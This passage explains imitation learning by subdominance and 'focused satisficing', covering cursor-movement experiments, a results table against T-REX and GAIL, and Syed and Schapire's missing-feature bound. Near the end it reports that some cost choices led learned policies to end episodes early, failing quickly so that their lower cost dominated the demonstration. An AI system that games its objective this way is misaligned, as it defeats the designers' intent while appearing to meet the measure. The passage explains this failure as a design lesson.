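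Ziebart and colleagues tested this on recordings of 20 people moving a cursor to a target on a screen. The costs were the squared distance from the target, velocity and acceleration, measured along the direct line to the target and at right angles to it. Their method dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum-entropy IRL. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised maximum-entropy IRL only to 72%. Unlike most of the experiments with ranked or noisy demonstrations, this one used human demonstrators. But a computer can move a cursor in a straight line without a tremor, which makes people easy to beat on sideways movement.

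*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) applies the same measure to tasks where finding the best trajectory directly is impractical. It uses subdominance as the training signal for reinforcement learning, without fitting a reward separately. The name comes from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing a hard decision look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. If a demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it, anything that dominates it should be acceptable too.

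The next table gives true scores. Partly trained programs provided the demonstrations for the first five tasks, and people with game controllers provided those for the last. The reward in one version of T-REX depends on the raw observations, and in the other on the same costs the satisficing method uses.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX with the costs | GAIL | Satisficing |
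|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar Lander | 113 | 284 | −171 | 195 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 601 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 | 489 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, people | 173 | 303 | −569 | −310 | −254 | 193 |

Satisficing beat the average demonstration in all six tasks, which no other method did, but it beat the best demonstration in only two. On the task with human players, it scored slightly higher than they did, 193 against 173, while three variants of the method that use the same costs scored between −76 and 6. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

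### When a relevant feature is missing

A guarantee that holds for any weights still covers only the features on the list. Syed and Schapire allow for missing features by defining a representation error ε_R, the largest amount by which the best weighted sum of the features misses the true reward in any state. In reward per step, the guarantee becomes:

true gain ≥ v* − 2ε_R

For the cyclist, v* is 0.1, so even without errors from limited data and imperfect optimisation, an unlisted feature that shifts a route's value by more than 0.05 could turn the promised gain into a loss. If the canal path is unlit and the cyclist rides home in the dark, alternating between the routes may well be worse than taking the back streets.

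The satisficing experiments may include a case of this. One version of the method learned its own costs from labels marking demonstrations as acceptable or not. On Lunar Lander, this version had the highest rate of dominating demonstrations on the original, hand-written costs, more than twice that of a randomly chosen demonstration. But its average score was −269, lower than the worst demonstration's. The hand-written costs covered position, speed and angle, but not whether the craft had landed safely, so they probably left out much of what the score rewards.

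The paper uses a toy example to show how such a failure can happen. Each step costs 10, and reaching the goal costs nothing. The demonstrator takes four steps and then reaches the goal, for a total cost of 40. One learner succeeds after six steps, for a total of 60. Another fails after three steps, for a total of only 30, so it dominates the demonstration. The paper reports that some choices of costs led to failures like this in training, most commonly with policies that learned to end episodes early.

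Adding a second cost, equal to 1 for failing, would fix the example because the learner that gives up would no longer dominate the demonstrator. The demonstration contains no failure, so the designer has to think of this cost.
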